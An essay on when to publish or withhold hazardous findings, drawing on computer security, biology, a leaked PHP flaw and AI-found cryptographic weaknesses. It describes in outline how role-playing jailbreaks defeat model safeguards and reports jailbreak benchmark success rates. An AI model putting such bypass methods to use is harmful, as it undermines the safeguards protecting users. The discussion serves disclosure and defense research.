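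Swire also explains why secrecy protects computers less well than armies. A hidden trap can surprise the first soldiers who reach it, and they may not get a second try. Hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program over and over with little effort, and learn from each attempt. People trying to jailbreak a public chatbot can do this too, although the company may close their accounts. The slogan against obscurity applies less well to biology, because someone trying to rediscover an unpublished laboratory technique has to run slow and expensive experiments.

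Even in computer security, Swire thought secrecy was more useful than advocates of open source claimed. Disclosure may help attackers, may not lead to better defenses, or may lead to defenses that don't reach the people who need them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides evidence that disclosure helps attackers. It compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. For disclosure to favor defenders, it has to help them enough to outweigh these effects.

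### Would attackers find out anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, develop a fuller set of questions for AI research. They ask whether attackers would discover the information themselves or get it from each other, and whether attackers could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether publication would get more people working on a solution, whether a good solution is possible, and whether it can spread to everyone who needs it.

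The answers depend on how skilled the attackers are. Publication most helps those who are skilled enough to use a paper but not skilled enough to do without it, a range Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Language models have probably moved both ends of this zone since 2020, because they can explain a paper to readers who could not have followed it alone and can help stronger attackers reach the result without it.

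A simple model combines the main factors. Let H be the harm if attackers know about a weakness and nobody defends against it. Let q be the chance that attackers would learn of it without publication, and s the share of the harm that defenders could prevent once they knew. If nobody publishes and defenders do nothing, the expected harm is qH. If somebody publishes, attackers certainly know, but defenders prevent part of the harm, which leaves (1 − s)H. Publishing is then safer when

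q + s > 1

Suppose attackers have a 60 percent chance of finding a software flaw even if no one publishes it, and defenders could prevent 90 percent of the harm by fixing it. If H is the harm attackers would do with the flaw unfixed, publishing cuts the expected harm from 0.6H to 0.1H. If the flaw has no good fix and defenders could prevent only 10 percent of the harm, publishing raises the expected harm from 0.6H to 0.9H.

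Warning defenders privately leaves an expected harm of q(1 − s)H, or 0.06H for the fixable flaw. This is better than publishing as long as the warning does not leak and reaches the same defenders that publishing would. If it reaches so few that they prevent only 30 percent of the harm, the expected harm rises to 0.42H, much worse than publishing. Swire similarly concluded, without the arithmetic, that disclosure does the most good when many outsiders must protect themselves and nobody can contact only the friendly ones.

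Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, so that each group can't use the others as an excuse. But withholding a result achieves little if others publish it, just as removing one federal map achieved little while shops sold the same chart.

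### Why software norms may not suit AI

The AI field borrowed its early ideas about disclosure from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. The makers of Grover, a model designed to write fake news, argued that attackers could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that obscurity does not work. A student who had replicated GPT-2 pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

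Shevlane and Dafoe warn that these arguments depend on how easy software is to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. In other fields, a fix may exist but spread slowly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. In nuclear engineering, publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would not help defenders build better bunkers.

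Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are hard to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognize each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might require monitoring ordinary calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Grover's developers found that the articles their detector missed were harder to detect afterward, unless they trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

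Their warning still holds for impersonation and propaganda, but it applies less to hacking. Models now find and exploit ordinary software flaws, which people can fix in the usual way. The effect of publishing depends on whether the target can be repaired, which varies more between kinds of misuse than between AI and other technologies.

### Three recommendations from biology

Lewis and colleagues recommend that biologists anticipate hazards before they do the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

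The 2011 dispute over bird flu research shows why timing matters. A Dutch virologist had already told a conference about making H5N1 contagious between mammals before an American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. A public argument over whether to suppress a result also draws attention to it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear most. RAND's Meselson Center asks researchers to assess information hazards before they submit a proposal, again by the middle of the project, and once more at the end. An independent reviewer can join the organization's leaders in deciding what to release.

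Because of the second recommendation, Lewis and colleagues treat two cases differently. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. Some experts thought the paper could only help an attacker, while others credited it with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think the case for publishing has to be unusually strong because the worst outcome would threaten civilization.

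In 2013, scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin appeared to work against it. This kept most other groups from working on a treatment. It also helped mistakes go uncorrected until other laboratories received samples and their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

Lewis and colleagues also suggest that a piece of partial information is more hazardous when few other pieces are missing and when it is the hardest one to find. This fits the earlier conditions for usefully withholding a piece. It also means that a harmless publication can become more dangerous as others supply the missing pieces.

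Their third recommendation is to look for options between full openness and full secrecy. One is to check who is asking for the information. Another, which they call "security by obscurity", includes not pointing out a discovery's possible misuse, writing in professional jargon, and relying on the fact that papers rarely convey practical know-how. This comes close to recommending practical obscurity for hazardous knowledge. They warn that such measures might not last as science becomes more accessible. Jargon now offers much less protection, because a language model can explain it to anyone. Leaving a misuse unmentioned still avoids an attention hazard, at least until someone asks a capable model to look for misuses.

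### Scores, tests and categories

AI developers and evaluators have to make these decisions about several kinds of information. Three common ones compare as follows:

| | Headline capability score | Detailed test set | Working misuse described only as a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | An idea of which model to try | Questions and answers they could reuse | A narrower search |
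| Would they learn it anyway? | Often, by trying the model | Only with expert effort | Depends on how obvious it is |
| What defenders gain | A reason to prepare | A way to check the score | A reason to look for similar cases |
| Can defenders act on it? | Yes, but only in general ways | Yes, if they test or build models | Sometimes, but many need the details |

A model's headline score usually seems worth publishing. An attacker who can use the model can find out much of what the score would reveal, and one who can't use it gains little from the score. Governments and other potential targets may not have thought to test the model. The main exception is a ranking of open-weight models by how much they help with a dangerous task, which would show attackers which one to download. Even that ranking may be worth publishing if it gives defenders enough time to prepare.

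A detailed test set is different because only a few developers and evaluators need all of it, and they can be contacted privately. If it were published, an attacker could use the expert questions and correct answers as a reliable guide, and developers could train their models on the set, which would make the test useless. Everyone else can learn a good deal from the method, the number of questions and a few harmless examples.

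The risk of naming only a category depends on how easily an attacker can search within it. A report that role-playing prompts can defeat a model's safeguards omits the exact wording, but an attacker could have another model write and test hundreds of versions. A report that a model can help with one broad type of laboratory problem leaves the attacker far more to do. In both cases, confirming that the method worked gives the attacker some of the official confirmation that worried Judge Warren.

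### The PHP leak of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites whose server-side language is known. In October 2026, its security team was preparing to announce two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. It planned to release the fixes at the same time, at 2 p.m. GMT on October 21.

Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that a day before the patch was due, a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' reference numbers, the affected versions and what an attacker could do with them. The leak was mainly an attention hazard, since the post described the flaws only in outline. The post also slightly overstated their severity and gave the wrong release date.

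Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, then pieced together which four versions would contain the fixes from PHP's public test builds, which the developers had to publish anyway. The team went on to release those four versions, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

Some attackers seem to have known about the flaws already. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes, on October 17, so the forum post cannot have caused it. Someone may have found the flaws independently or learned of them from an earlier leak. Either way, q was probably higher than a secret release plan would suggest.

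Publishing the fixes also helped attackers, who can compare old and new code to see what changed. Ionut Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) that demonstration attacks on the flaws, nicknamed "PHP2Shell," appeared around the time of the release. Mass activity began shortly afterward, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

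The leak gave defenders some extra warning too. European and British authorities told organizations to prepare, and the EU's response team suggested that those unable to patch at once take exposed systems offline. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Cisco, Red Hat and other companies publishing advice while suppliers checked their products. But many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, and InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether they had it.

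Keeping the flaws secret briefly made sense while there was no fix. Once there was one, the team had to publish, because it could not have reached the owners of so many websites privately and some attackers apparently already knew. It is hard to say whether the leak did more harm than good. It came less than a day before the planned announcement, while some servers could stay exposed for months because the fix spread slowly.

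### Restricted findings in cryptography

The cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 are harder to fix. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

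The companies restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. They told people to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies also brought their own move forward, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two official notices from December 2. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, although a threat can be significant without being immediate. Johnson (2026), in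 *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as strong evidence that encryption was not about to collapse.

Anthropic and OpenAI said they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn before release what the models can do, and to find weaknesses early so that defenders have time to act.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work in cryptography, called that week for careful disclosure without slowing research. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited Goldwasser when defending their tests and noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some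 evidence that others could too. But both have unusually strong models, so this is weaker evidence about what ordinary attackers could do.

Stopping research would leave defenders less informed without making the mathematics any safer. Publishing the methods is riskier, because a fix exists but will take time to spread. If the companies need until 2027 to switch, less well-equipped organizations may need longer. New standards also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and could decrypt later. For now, it therefore seems right to publish the warning and withhold the methods.

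Because the companies did not name any affected algorithm, attackers have to search widely, but defenders also have a hard time knowing what to replace first. Bitcoin, for example, relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorized a payment, and the companies did not say whether that mathematics was affected. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement, then fell back the same day.

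### Proposals for graded disclosure

Computer security researchers mostly favor graded disclosure, in which the people who can fix a problem learn of it first and the public learns later. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes this view as widely held in the field. Recent proposals for AI differ in how they grade disclosure.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators can question the model but get little other information. At the second, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information about how the company built and tested it. At the third, they can fully examine the model's internal workings, train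 it further, and see comprehensive documentation.

More access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss and avoid exaggerating others. They also need enough time, and Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an evaluator with deep access could leak ways around a model's safeguards, misuse a version that never refuses, or carry one company's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity records and supervised reading rooms. The suspected leak among Microsoft's security partners is a reason to give only a few evaluators full access.

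The public learns little from access levels about what a company is withholding. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a public log of withheld material. Researchers would choose between full publication, publication with parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. For every restriction, a committee including at least one independent reviewer would record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, and whether a milder restriction would work. The log would list the kind of material withheld, the committee members' names, and a date for reconsidering the decision. Anyone could challenge a decision, and a second committee with at least half its members new would review it. A very specific entry could become an attention hazard, so the descriptions would have to stay fairly broad.

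MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has already tried a version of graded disclosure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 percent of ordinary harmful prompts and 18.65 percent of the same prompts altered by a jailbreak. MLCommons published each model's overall result and the average results across models for each type of harm and attack. It withheld the exact prompts, the attack code and each model's results by type of harm, which it reserves for approved auditors and researchers.

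Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish more than averages across models, because specialized knowledge is a major obstacle to making such weapons. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish each model's results eventually, because child-safety experts said the results would help organizations that respond to it. Since both subjects are extremely sensitive, the different plans are a good example of deciding by who would use the information.

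### The accountability objection

Secrecy can also protect the people who keep the secrets. *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that companies can hide their weaknesses if nobody requires them to disclose problems. Public reports of network outages, for example, force telephone companies to improve their service. Journalists made a similar complaint about the Medico ruling. An AI company that withholds its tests could reassure regulators by exaggerating a model's safety, or impress investors by exaggerating its power, and outsiders would have trouble checking either claim.

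Hall and colleagues trace the security field's distrust of secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a system can make an attack harder, but object to relying on this as the main protection. Their argument is strong against AI safeguards that work only while their design is secret, but weaker against withholding hazardous knowledge, because publishing instructions for making a pathogen does not make anyone more resistant to it.

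Withheld evidence may also be weak. The botulinum scientists' error lasted longer because few people could check their work. MLCommons withheld its detailed results partly because they were unreliable. Its automated judge made more errors than the organization's target allowed, and MLCommons had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm. MLCommons disclosed these problems, but a less candid organization could have cited only safety as its reason. Published work may also go unchecked. In a pilot study of ten published papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, although the sample was small and one person did all the coding.

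The best reply to the objection is that a restriction can itself be public and open to review. Anthropic's ledger gives the number of unfixed flaws without showing where they are. Navaie's log would do something similar for research and is meant to keep safety from becoming an excuse for "selective opacity". An entry for the cryptographic findings could name the reviewers and set a date in 2027 to reconsider withholding the methods.

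Nobody can tell from a log whether the withheld evidence is sound. Someone has to read the evidence, and that person should not depend on the company for money or future access. MLCommons reports that one of its member organizations has reviewed its attack code, which is better than no review but doesn't meet this standard. Its auditors would be more convincing if they came from outside the consortium and could publish their conclusions without its approval.
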